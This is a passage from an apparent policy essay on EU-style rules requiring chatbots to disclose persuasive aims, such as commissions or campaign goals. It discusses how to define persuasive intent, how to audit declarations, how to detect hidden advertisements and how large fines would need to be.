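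Such a rule would also have to make whoever sets the chatbot's aim responsible for disclosing it. Article 50(1) puts its disclosure duty on the provider, usually the company that built the chatbot. When a campaign rents a finished chatbot and writes its instructions, the campaign knows the aim but the provider may not.

They would also have to define persuasive intent. One option is to cover any chatbot that puts someone else's interests ahead of the user's, but a campaigner who sincerely believes that a policy would benefit voters could argue that this definition does not cover her chatbot. Another option is to cover any chatbot instructed to lead users to a conclusion chosen in advance. An auditor could check this by reading the instructions, without deciding whose interests they serve.

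The second definition is easier to enforce but covers more. It would include a health service's chatbot that encourages vaccination and an app that helps people stop smoking. If every such chatbot carried the same warning, users might stop reading it, and some would resist good advice. Lawmakers could exempt aims that are obvious from the context, such as discouraging cigarettes in an app for quitting smoking. The exemption should not cover further aims, such as selling the user a particular brand of nicotine gum.

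Neither definition easily covers an AI companion that a company has trained to keep people talking, because there may be no written instruction to disclose. To cover it, the law would have to require the company to disclose what it rewarded in training as well as what it wrote in the prompt.

Commercial secrecy is easier to deal with. A user needs only a sentence or two, such as "This assistant earns a commission on the hotels it recommends". Auditors could read the full instructions in confidence, as Lin and colleagues propose. Similarly, under the political advertising regulation, firms that answer requests for their records can give amounts as ranges to protect legitimate commercial interests.

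A company could also lie about its chatbot's aim. Under the political advertising regulation, firms that sell advertising services must have sponsors correct declarations that are plainly wrong. Companies that supply AI models could do the same for chatbots by comparing the declared aim with the chatbot's instructions, which pass through their systems. This would not work for a campaign that runs an openly available model on its own computers.

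Software could find some undeclared advertisements. Heineking and colleagues trained detectors on chatbot answers into which researchers had inserted advertisements, then tested them on advertisements written by other models and in other styles. The best detectors remained largely reliable, but simpler ones that could run on an ordinary user's device did not. A good detector still cannot show that anyone paid for the text it finds. A hidden political aim would be harder to detect than an advertisement, because there may be no brand name to look for.

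Because auditors would miss some false declarations, the fine would have to be larger than the profit from lying. Suppose a false declaration earns a large company €1 million, and auditors have a 1 in 20 chance of catching it. The fine would have to exceed €20 million to make lying unprofitable. If lawmakers used the same ceiling as for Article 50, only companies with a turnover above about €670 million could be fined that much. Doubling the chance of detection would lower the required fine to €10 million, which the ceiling allows for any large company. Without access to instructions and real conversations, auditors are unlikely to catch even 1 in 20 false declarations.
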